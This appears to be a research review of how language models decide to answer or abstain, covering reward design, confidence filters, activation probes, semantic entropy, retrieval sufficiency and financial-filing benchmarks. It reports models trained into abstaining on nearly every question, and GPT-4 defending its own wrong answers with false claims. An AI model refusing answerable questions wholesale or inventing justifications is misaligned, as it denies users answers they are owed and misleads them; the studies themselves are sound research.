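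For each question, the model produces several answers, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose that six of eight answers are wrong and two are abstentions. If a wrong answer loses one point and an abstention scores zero, the average reward is −0.75, so the abstentions are above average and become more common. Gao and colleagues found that such groups dominated early in training, and the models learned to abstain broadly, even on questions they could have learned to answer. In one version, Llama ended up abstaining on every question. All its answers then earned the same reward, so it had nothing further to learn from.

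*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports an even sharper collapse in agents that search for information before answering. With a reward of only 0.05 for refusing, they refused 99.9% of the time. If a wrong answer scored zero, refusing was the better choice only when the chance of being right was below 5%, yet a version fine-tuned without any refusals got 53% of the questions right.

Training can also reward a model for abstaining too often. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a model earned 1 point for a right answer or for openly admitting uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. Abstaining always earned the full point, so the model could get the highest score by never answering. Yet it abstained on only 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a set about mostly obscure subjects, and 27.5% in GPQA. According to the paper, the model kept the answers it was confident about because that changed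 its behaviour least.

Training also cannot reinforce abstentions that never occur. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" on medical exam questions. Raising it from −0.5 to 0.3 took one small model, Granite-3.3-2B, from never abstaining to always abstaining. Another, Qwen-3-4B, reached a more useful balance, abstaining on 41% of questions while its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. But the method failed on open-ended questions because the models said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce the response.

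Gao and colleagues ran into the same problem when they started with a purely binary reward and rewarded abstention only later. Llama had already stopped abstaining by the second stage, so there were no abstentions to reward, and it still answered every question. Commercial training also proceeds in stages, so an early stage that rewards only right answers may remove a behaviour that a later one is supposed to strengthen.

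KARL avoids both failures by setting the reward for each question separately. The model loses a point for abstaining if any of its sampled answers is right, and gains one if none is. In the first stage, half the questions keep the binary reward, which keeps the model from learning to abstain on everything. Gao and colleagues conclude that KARL achieves the best balance, but whether it does depends on how heavily errors count. If a wrong answer cancels out a right one, KARL scores higher than the plain penalty for Llama (26.0 to 23.4 points per 100 questions) but lower for Qwen (2.1 to 6.8).

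### Choosing which answers to show

Developers can filter a model's answers instead of retraining it to abstain. In October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. The model was supposed to answer only if its chance of being right was above 65% in one test and 85% in another. Their simplest filter used the model's own confidence, rescaled as described above. They also trained a separate selector on 8,000 of the model's answers, labelled right or wrong.

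The table gives averages over the two thresholds for 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection.

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Reinforcement learning (four versions) | 27.5% to 46.3% | 22.1% to 31.0% |
| Filter on rescaled confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% |

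The selector answered more questions than the simple filter and got fewer of them wrong. Per 100 questions, it gave about 26 right answers and 4 or 5 wrong ones, and left 69 unanswered. Telling the model the threshold gave about 45 right and 34 wrong, so the selector prevented some 30 errors but also lost 19 right answers. The reinforcement-learning results varied so much between training runs that Terven and colleagues could not say which version was best.

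The selector did much worse on questions from another collection, NQ-Open. It answered 9.5% of them and got 43% of those wrong, so abstaining on everything would have scored better. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been right, because the automatic grading accepted only listed answers. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses and found 40 that the grading had wrongly marked as errors. After these corrections, the selector kept its advantage on TriviaQA, but the NQ-Open results did not establish that it was better than abstaining. These findings suggest that a selector trained on one kind of question needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

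### Prompts that announce the stakes

Prompting requires even fewer resources and works on models whose internals are private. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence and told them that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. The prompt also listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The table shows GPT-5 mini's results per 100 PopQA questions, calculated from the published rates.

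| Method | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Keeping the answers with the highest stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 44 |

I-CALM prevented 32 wrong answers but also 9 right ones. With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 70%. GPT-5 mini was right on 64.5% of the questions it answered, so it was still overconfident. But the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy fell from about 17 percentage points without the payoffs and principles to 10 with them.

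Ranking answers by stated confidence worked slightly better than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini, but I-CALM did better on the other two models that Zong and colleagues tested. When allowed to say "I don't know", Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29%, and the older Llama-3-8B 0.2%.

Telling a model the stakes changes which answers it gives, but can't give it a fact it doesn't know. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the binary reward raised Llama's share of right answers from 38.7% to 56.3%, which no filter or prompt of this kind could do. Developers therefore have a good reason to use binary rewards even if they ignore leaderboards.

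### How well the incentive argument holds up

The experiments strongly support the narrow form of the argument, that what a developer rewards has a large effect on how often a model guesses. With the same model and questions, changing the reward from binary to penalised moved Llama from answering everything to leaving more than half the questions unanswered.

The training experiments give less support to the idea that grading is the main cause of hallucination. Training models to imitate complete answers also stopped them from abstaining, and interference from new facts made models get questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly. Even with a penalty for errors, Llama got 11.5% of the questions wrong, a quarter of those it answered. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes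 but do not separate the two empirically.

The claim about leaderboards is the least tested. No experiment here measures how benchmark scores influence a company's decisions, and GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample. OpenAI released it even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, presumably because the company cared more about the large drop in wrong answers.

Most of the controlled training experiments used open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which may differ from leading systems in some respects. A larger model knows more, so fewer of its practice questions produce only wrong answers and abstentions, and it should be less likely to slide into always abstaining. Models such as GPT-5-mini already abstain often, so training has abstentions to reinforce. Leading developers also combine many rewards, and outsiders don't know the mixture. The effects probably run in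 the same direction in leading systems, since the leading models of early 2026 were also overconfident under announced penalties, but the percentages may differ.

Another limit is that nearly all these experiments used short questions with one answer, where a model either responds or abstains. A summary like the one Bing gave of Gap's results contains many separate claims, and a model may need to abstain on only some of them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their reward suits such long answers poorly, because it scores answers only as right, wrong or abstained.

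## What the inside of a model reveals when it answers without knowing

Training can teach a model to abstain on the right questions only if something in the model distinguishes those questions from the rest. Researchers have found usable signals in the calculations a model performs as it produces an answer, and in how much its answers vary when they ask it the same question repeatedly. Some errors, however, are hard to detect from either signal.

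### Reading a signal and testing whether it matters

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the token has a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. Each layer adds to these numbers, and the model calculates next-token probabilities from the final list.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Researchers have the model answer thousands of questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and train the probe to predict the mark from the activations. They usually report the result as an AUROC score, which measures how often a right answer is rated higher than a wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. Steyvers and colleagues applied the same measure to people's ratings, and their readers scored about 0.6.

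A probe can also score well by detecting something other than correctness. If a model's wrong answers to trivia questions are longer than its right ones, the probe may learn to detect length, and then fail on questions where that pattern doesn't hold. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) prevented this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether the added word was appropriate. Every answer appeared equally often with each word, so the probe couldn't predict the right word from length alone.

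They trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on that collection and two others. These are the AUROC scores for Gemma 2 2B:

| Test questions | Conventional probe | Probe with the added word |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| HaluEval | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| PopQA | 0.54 | 0.65 |

The conventional probe was slightly better on familiar material but much worse on unfamiliar material. Across three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, the new probe did better in five of six tests on unfamiliar collections. The two probes also differ in where in the text they read activations, so the added word may not explain the whole improvement. A score of 0.65 is still far too low to rely on.

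Other results suggest that no single "truth signal" works everywhere. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, confirmed that activations contain information about whether an answer is true, but found that a probe trained on one skill transfers poorly to others. Servedio et al. (2025) objected that many earlier studies used artificial sentences, so their results may not apply well to text a model writes itself.

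Even a good probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers remove the contribution of one part of the model, or strengthen a particular pattern in its activations, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, and random changes of the same size don't have the same effect, the part or pattern probably helps cause the behaviour.

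### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used both approaches to study how models handle names. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

The researchers searched the activations with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into a few patterns from a large dictionary. One pattern was active almost only on known names, and another almost only on unknown ones, for all four types of name. The "unknown" pattern also responded to slightly altered names, such as "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

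The researchers then put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern raised refusals to almost 100%, and removing it from the model made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" pattern had a smaller effect on average, but it could turn a refusal into a hallucination. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but it invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" pattern.

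The effects were weaker in two larger models. The interventions were also about twice the size of the activations they altered, so they show that these patterns can control refusals, but not how much they do so in ordinary use.

When a model recalls a fact, components called attention heads move information about the name to the end of the question, where the model starts its answer. Ferrando and colleagues found that strengthening the "unknown" pattern made these heads give less weight to the name. The pattern therefore seems to interfere with recall as well as encourage refusal.

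The patterns came from the pretrained model, yet they affected refusals in the chat version. This suggests that the pretrained model can already tell which names are unfamiliar, and post-training only has to teach it what to do when one appears. But the patterns had little influence on what the model said about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for names it didn't know.

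A related Gemma model had a more general pattern that was stronger before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on news reports about undisclosed or unexplained events, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

### How a familiar name can cause a hallucination

In 2025, Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in one of its commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. The model produced "Pickleball" when they presented the question as plain text to be continued, but when they asked it as a user would ask an assistant, it produced an apology and a statement that it had no record of such a person.

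The difference came from a group of "can't answer" patterns that are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Familiar names activate "known" patterns, which suppress this default. A question about Michael Jordan activates them strongly, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known" patterns for the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport.

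Contrary to expectations, strengthening the "unknown name" patterns did not by itself make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Most interventions also had to be very strong to have an effect. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

They also examined a hallucination that occurred without any interference. They asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The error probably arose in four steps:

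1. The "can't answer" patterns started out active, as they do for any question.
2. Karpathy's name activated several of the "known" patterns, though less strongly than Jordan's had.
3. Those patterns suppressed the "can't answer" patterns, although the model could not reliably name one of his papers.
4. With the refusal out of the way, the model produced a likely continuation, which was a famous title from Karpathy's field.

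When the researchers suppressed the "known" patterns strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined without any interference when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study.

The mechanism therefore treats a familiar name as a sign that the model can answer, but a model can have a lot of information about a person or company and still lack the particular fact a user wants. For example, Gap's name is very common in training text, while its latest operating margin is not. A mechanism like this might have made Bing Chat less likely to abstain, but nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI could examine the activations of the model it used.

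### The margin between answering and abstaining

Most questions don't depend on recognising a name. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied abstention more broadly in ten models from five developers, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They examined the models just before they produced the first token of a reply.

At that point the model has a score for every possible token, which it converts into probabilities. The researchers listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot", and treated all others as the start of an answer. They then calculated

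margin = highest score of an answering token − highest score of an abstaining token.

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25. Scores convert to probabilities exponentially, so the most likely answering token was e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable as the most likely abstaining token. Across all the tests, the sign of the margin matched what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases.

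The questions, half of them unanswerable, came from three collections. The table shows the published results averaged over the ten models.

| Collection | Why some questions are unanswerable | Unanswerable, but the model leans towards answering | Answerable, but the model leans towards abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows the answer | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage supplied does not contain it | 39% | 22% |
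| MuSiQue | One of the documents needed is missing | 10% | 42% |

The margin helps distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Its mean AUROC was 0.811, meaning that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time. The scores ranged from 0.640 for a small Llama model on SQuAD 2.0 to 0.913 for Qwen 3.5 9B on MuSiQue. However, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

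Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a failure of control rather than of knowledge, because the model has a signal but doesn't act on it. The margins alone don't prove that. If the margins of the two kinds of question formed bell curves of equal width, then with an AUROC of 0.811, even the best cut-off would misclassify about 27% of each kind. The model would therefore make roughly the observed number of errors even if it used the signal as well as possible. The model's individual parts provide better evidence for a failure of control.

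### Early pushes and late corrections

The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and MLP sublayers. To find which of these matter, the researchers gave each candidate part a dial that could reduce its output to zero. They adjusted the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they added pressure to turn all the dials up and, in a separate run, to turn them all down. Most dials moved with the pressure, but some resisted it. The researchers call the parts with these resistant dials the commit-abstain circuit, which is typically about 5% of a model's parts.

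Some of these parts promote answering and others promote abstaining. The push towards answering builds up over the first 80% of the layers, even on questions where the model eventually abstains, and the parts that promote abstaining act mostly after that. When a model answers an unanswerable question, those parts have acted too late and too weakly to reverse the margin in favour of answering.

To test this account, the researchers amplified each group. Amplifying the abstaining parts up to threefold cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. (These figures come from the half of the questions set aside for testing, so they differ slightly from the averages above.) Even with a thousandfold amplification, the models still answered some unanswerable questions. When the researchers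 amplified the answering parts tenfold, the models declined almost no answerable questions.

Switching off the abstaining parts made models answer more often, as expected, but so did switching off the answering parts. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the answering parts also carry much of the information that separates the two kinds of question, and the mean AUROC fell by 0.17 without them. The evidence that answering builds up early and correction comes late is fairly strong, but the model doesn't divide neatly into parts that promote answering and parts that restrain it.

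The researchers also trained a small network to decide whether to answer or abstain. It takes as input the separate contributions of the circuit's parts, before the model adds them together.

| Test questions | Margin alone | Added network |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision | 69.2% | 81.4% |
| Answerable, but declined | 32.0% | 12.7% |
| Unanswerable, but answered | 29.6% | about 24.5% |

The 24.5% follows from the other two figures for the network, since half the questions were answerable. The 12.2 percentage point improvement supports the idea that models contain information they don't use. But most of the improvement comes from answering questions that the model would otherwise have declined unnecessarily. The network would still allow about five in six of the answers that the margin alone wrongly allowed.

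Locating the circuit was also only modestly better than using the full activations, as the existing detector HaMI does. The added network had a mean AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.838 for HaMI. On two new collections of questions, the network's decisions were correct more often than the margin's for all ten models and for two larger ones, with 27 and 35 billion parameters. The average gain on these questions was 6.9 points.

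Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They studied only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones. They measured the margin before the reply began, so their account only partly covers what happens once a model starts writing. Their list of 17 tokens may also miss some ways of abstaining.

### Asking the same question again

Detectors that read activations need access to a model's internals. Anyone can ask a chatbot the same question ten times, however, and see whether the answers agree. The difficulty is that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of text with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by measuring variation in meaning:

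1. The model answers the question ten times, with its usual randomness.
2. A language model sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. The method measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

The measure in the third step is entropy, which is zero when all the answers fall into one group and rises as they spread out. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the groups, then

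semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

If a model gives a retailer's operating margin as 7.2% in five of ten answers, 6.4% in three and 5.9% in two, the semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03. It would be 0 if all ten answers gave 7.2%, however they were worded, and 2.30 if each gave a different figure. The full method weights answers by the probabilities the model assigns them, but simply counting them works about as well.

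In one of the paper's examples, a model gave three completely different descriptions of the function of a protein called STARD10, and the resulting high score correctly signalled a hallucination. The method can also raise false alarms. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the grouping step treated the dates as different meanings.

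Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its mean AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording. A probe on the model's activations scored 0.687, and the probability the model gave to its answer being true scored 0.698. For longer texts, the researchers split the answer into separate claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had the model answer them again. On biographies written by GPT-4, this procedure found false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

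Later tests on newer models show how much the result depends on the kind of error. When Nguyen and colleagues compared methods for telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, semantic entropy's AUROC averaged only 0.53. That task is different from telling right answers from wrong ones. A model may answer an unanswerable question the same way every time, or answer an answerable question in several ways.

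### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy detects answers that are wrong and arbitrary. If a model has learned a common misconception, it may give the same wrong answer every time. All ten answers then fall into one group, and the entropy is zero, as it would be for a fact the model had learned well. Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't meant for such errors.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further answers all meant the same as the original wrong one. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the models and two question sets.

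| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89 to 0.95 | 0.79 to 0.88 |

Semantic entropy failed partly because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the answers agreed. The drop in the probes' scores is more informative, since a probe doesn't depend on variation between answers. It suggests that when a model always repeats an error, its internal state also looks more like it does when the model knows the answer.

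Adding a second model helped because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. In two model families, repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly as models grew, even though errors that vary became much rarer.

When a model reasons before answering, its wrong answers may be more likely to repeat. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested each of two Qwen3 models with its reasoning mode on and off, keeping the model otherwise the same. On one set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model to the same problem matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. Reasoning raised the match rate in all ten comparisons, which tested both models on five sets of mathematics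 and multiple-choice questions.

Reasoning also prevented many errors, cutting the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right from 36.9% to 13.6%. Users of a reasoning model would therefore see fewer wrong answers, but asking again would probably expose a smaller proportion of them. Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard with the same weakness on leading models. It had the models abstain only if two answers disagreed, so it could not catch an error that appeared in both.

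### Unanswerable questions and misread figures

Most of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, because researchers can inspect their activations. Claude 3.5 Haiku is an exception, but it is several generations old. The developers of leading models could run the same tests, and the results might differ, since some of those models decline to answer far more readily.

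If Bing's model received only an excerpt of Gap's release that lacked the operating margin, its situation was much like that of SQuAD 2.0 questions whose passage does not contain the answer. The ten models leaned towards answering those questions 39% of the time. In that case, an early push towards answering, helped by a familiar company name, could explain the invented figure.

If the input contained the whole release, the question was answerable, and even a perfect abstention signal would not have stopped the model from answering. The mistake would have been in choosing or copying the figure. Repeating the question might have exposed the 5.9% as an error if other runs had given different numbers, but a model could easily confuse the reported and adjusted gross margins the same way every time. Semantic entropy has had little testing on this kind of error. Farquhar and colleagues removed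 the source passages from their questions because models that had them made too few mistakes to study.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) comes closer to the Gap case. It uses probes to detect statements that a source document does not support. The probes use the activations of a second model that processes the finished text, so they work even when the model that wrote it is closed to outsiders. They scored 0.859 on average across several types of task. But the paper did not test probes on the writing models' own activations, so it does not establish whether a model that misreports a document has any internal signal of the mistake.

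## Why models misreport a document they have been given

Bing's errors about Gap and Lululemon have five candidate causes:

- The system cut the relevant passage or never retrieved it.
- The system supplied related text that did not answer the question, and the model filled the gap.
- The model produced a figure it remembered from training instead of the one in the text.
- The model copied a real figure but attached it to the wrong label, period or company.
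- An early mistake led to later ones.

Most experiments on these causes use questions with one short answer, which makes errors easy to count. But writing a summary also involves choosing which figures to report and how to describe them.

### Too little text

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) investigated how many errors come from missing text and how many from a model's failure to use the text it has. They call a text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. A sufficient text can still be false, because the definition only requires that it support an answer.

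The researchers labelled 115 difficult questions by hand. Each came with retrieved text, which often mentioned the right person or event without answering the question. The text was sufficient for 63 questions and insufficient for the other 52. The table shows percentages of each group.

| Model | Sufficient text: right / wrong / unanswered | Insufficient text: right / wrong / unanswered |
|---|---|---|
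| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 3.2 / 11.1 | 9.6 / 36.5 / 53.8 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 12.7 / 4.8 | 23.1 / 15.4 / 61.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 14.3 / 1.6 | 9.6 / 40.4 / 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 / 17.5 / 4.8 | 7.7 / 19.2 / 73.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 25.4 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 34.6 / 55.8 |

All five models got some questions wrong even with sufficient text, so better retrieval would not prevent every error. But error rates were much higher with insufficient text, especially among the questions that the models chose to answer. Claude got 4% of its answers wrong with sufficient text and 79% without it. The figures were 15% and 81% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 13% and 40% for GPT-4o. These percentages come from small numbers of answers; GPT-4o answered only 20 of the questions with insufficient text. The two groups also contain different questions, so some of the gap may reflect difficulty.

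Joren and colleagues then had Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose labels had matched the human ones 93% of the time, label whether the text was sufficient for about 1,450 more questions from three public collections. When the text was insufficient, the leading models were still right in 35% to 62% of cases. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had a good chance of being right. In other cases the model had learned the answer in training, or it combined a fact from the text with others it had learned. A system that abstained whenever the text was insufficient would lose all of these right answers.

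Adding text can also make a model answer more often without making it much more reliable. One example is Mistral 7B, a small open model, on Musique, a set of questions that each require several facts. Without any text, it got 6.6% right and 63.6% wrong, and left 29.8% unanswered. With retrieved text, it got 28.8% right and 59.4% wrong, and left 11.8% unanswered. The text reduced abstentions by 18 percentage points but wrong answers by only about 4.

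The researchers tried to restore some of those abstentions by fine-tuning Mistral on 2,000 examples. In 400 of them, all with insufficient text, they replaced the answer with "I don't know". The tuned model did worse than before, abstaining on just 2.2% of questions and getting 74.8% wrong. A separate filter worked better. It combined a sufficiency label and the model's confidence into a score, and withheld answers that scored below a chosen threshold. For Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, this raised the share of right answers among those given by up to 2 to 10 percentage points. Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* suggests checking whether the text is sufficient before the model answers, and retrieving more if it isn't.

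The benefit of giving a model more text depends on where the answer is. When Joren and colleagues raised the limit from 2,000 tokens to 6,000, the share of questions with sufficient text rose modestly, and a further increase to 10,000 made almost no difference. The collections they used consist mainly of encyclopedia passages and web pages. An earnings release has its balance sheet near the end, so a limit that hardly matters for a trivia question could cut off the company's cash and inventory figures.

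### When memory and the document disagree

A model may have the right figure in its input and still produce one it learned in training. To study such conflicts, researchers plant a false answer in the text and see whether the model repeats it. Joren and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Jian Xie and others, who either replaced a name in a passage or had a language model write a passage supporting the wrong name. Models usually gave the answer in a coherent passage when that passage was the only evidence, even if it contradicted what they had learned. When the input also contained a passage that matched what they had learned, they tended to give that passage's answer instead.

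When a model summarizes an earnings release, the release is normally right and the model's training data is out of date. If the input contains only the new release, these results suggest that the model will usually follow it. The risk of error is greater if the search also returns last year's release, because the old figures in the input may match those the model learned in training.

Filling gaps from memory can raise a model's benchmark score but cause errors in use. Many questions in public benchmarks concern facts that were in the training data, so a model that relies on memory gets extra questions right. When it summarizes a company's latest results, it fills a gap with an older figure or one that only looks plausible.

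Benchmarks sometimes count a faithful answer as an error. Joren and colleagues examined wrong answers that models gave despite having sufficient text. In some cases, the source and the benchmark's answer key disagreed. In others, the model had all the necessary facts but combined them incorrectly or made an arithmetic mistake. In many cases, the researchers could not determine the cause.

### Errors that lead to further errors

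Once a model has written something false, the false statement becomes part of its input. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested what follows with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- Is this number prime? (It always was.)
- Has there ever been a US senator who represented a given state and attended a given college? (There never had been.)
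- Given a list of 12 flights, can a traveller get from one city to another? (Never.)

They put the questions to GPT-3.5 and to GPT-4, an early version of which ran Bing Chat. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", which meant choosing an answer before doing any of the work. GPT-3.5 got 39.9% of the questions right and GPT-4 only 16.6%. After a wrong answer, the models always went on to justify it. GPT-4, for example, wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. (That product is 9,685.)

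The researchers then asked each model about its own false claims from these justifications, each in a new conversation. GPT-3.5 rejected 67% of its claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. When asked separately, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9,677. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models had often made these claims to stay consistent with their first word, not because they lacked the knowledge.

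The right answer to each of the example follow-up questions is "no", so a model that tends to answer "no" would appear to recognise its errors whether or not it did. The researchers also chose problems that a model can't solve in a single step, so the error rates are weak evidence about ordinary questions.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed all the errors on senators and cut the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. But in about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers, the reasoning contained a false claim that the model could reject when asked about it separately. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to learned associations between pieces of text. A false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens the association with the false outcome, making that outcome more likely to appear again.

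Zhang and colleagues suggested training models on examples in which a wrong solution leads to an apology and a correction. Developers have since moved in that direction. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's reasoning models learn through training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. They also reason before they answer, so they no longer have to commit to an answer with its first word. An error partway through the reasoning can still affect everything after it, but the 2023 percentages should not be applied to these models.

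### Finding numbers in company filings

FinanceBench, a 2023 test from Patronus AI, consists of questions about company filings. GPT-4 Turbo with a retrieval system answered wrongly or declined to answer 81% of the time. Models from 2025 do much better when given the relevant tables.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can restore numbers removed from the annual reports of 453 large American companies. Each test item is a sentence from the section where managers discuss the results, with one number removed. The model also receives the sentences on either side and all the section's tables, 19 on average. The test includes only the 2,406 numbers that three leading models all classified as possible to work out from this material.

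An answer counts as right if the number matches, after allowance for rounding and for different ways of writing it, and the unit matches too. These are the percentages for five of the 16 models:

| Model | Right overall | Number right, ignoring the unit | Direct lookup | Calculation from two items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6 | 95.8 | 97.0 | 94.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9 | 97.8 | 91.8 | 96.3 |
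| GPT-4.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 91.1 | 77.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 73.9 | 76.7 | 73.5 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0 | 40.9 | 34.7 | 53.3 |

In a direct lookup, such as finding Gap's revenue, the answer is in a single table cell. A calculation from two items might be gross profit divided by sales. Gemini's overall score is lower mostly because of errors in units, and an answer that only omits a dollar sign counts as wrong, so Gemini may have been the more accurate of the top two for practical purposes.

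Scale errors are among the most common mistakes. A model finds the right digits but writes "$150" when the figure in the report is $150 million. Correcting these errors alone would raise Llama's score from 37.0% to 57.7%. A reader would probably notice that a large company had not earned $150, but might miss a mix-up between millions and billions in a less familiar item.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends mainly on how complex the reasoning is. That fits their pilot test of 300 numbers checked by people, but the main results are less clear, because three of the five models in the table did better on calculations from two items than on simple lookups. The main test also contains only ten numbers of the hardest type, which needs three or more items or several steps. Gemini got nine of these right, Claude eight and GPT-4.1 three, so the 10% to 20% failure rate that the paper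 reports for the best models on this type represents one or two wrong answers.

One item shows what the hardest questions involve. The sentence describes how, in January 2023, a property fund bought 90% of a venture for a hidden amount. The venture then bought a shopping centre called Mohawk Commons, in Schenectady, New York, for $62.1 million including transaction costs. The model has to supply the hidden amount. The relevant part of the accompanying table is as follows:

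| Investment | Ownership | Share of debt | Interest rate | Loan due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gotham | 49% | $8.5 million | 8.36% | March 2024 |
| Mohawk Commons | 18.1% | $7.2 million | 5.80% | March 2028 |
| Total | | $188.8 million | | |

The correct answer is $20.2 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both took 90% of the purchase price and answered $55.9 million, ignoring the mortgage. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the table:

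1. The company's 18.1% share of the debt is $7.2 million, so the whole mortgage is 7.2 ÷ 0.181, which Gemini gave as $39.7 million.
2. The buyers paid the rest of the price themselves: 62.1 − 39.7 = $22.4 million.
3. The fund's 90% share of that is $20.2 million.

Gemini's method was sensible, but it reached the exact answer partly by luck. The mortgage comes to $39.8 million when rounded correctly, and without intermediate rounding the final answer is $20.1 million, which the test would have marked wrong. The debt figure in the table is also rounded, so the material does not determine the answer to the nearest $0.1 million. The two models that failed still made clear errors. Both did a correct calculation on the wrong quantity, and $55.9 million looks as precise as the right answer.

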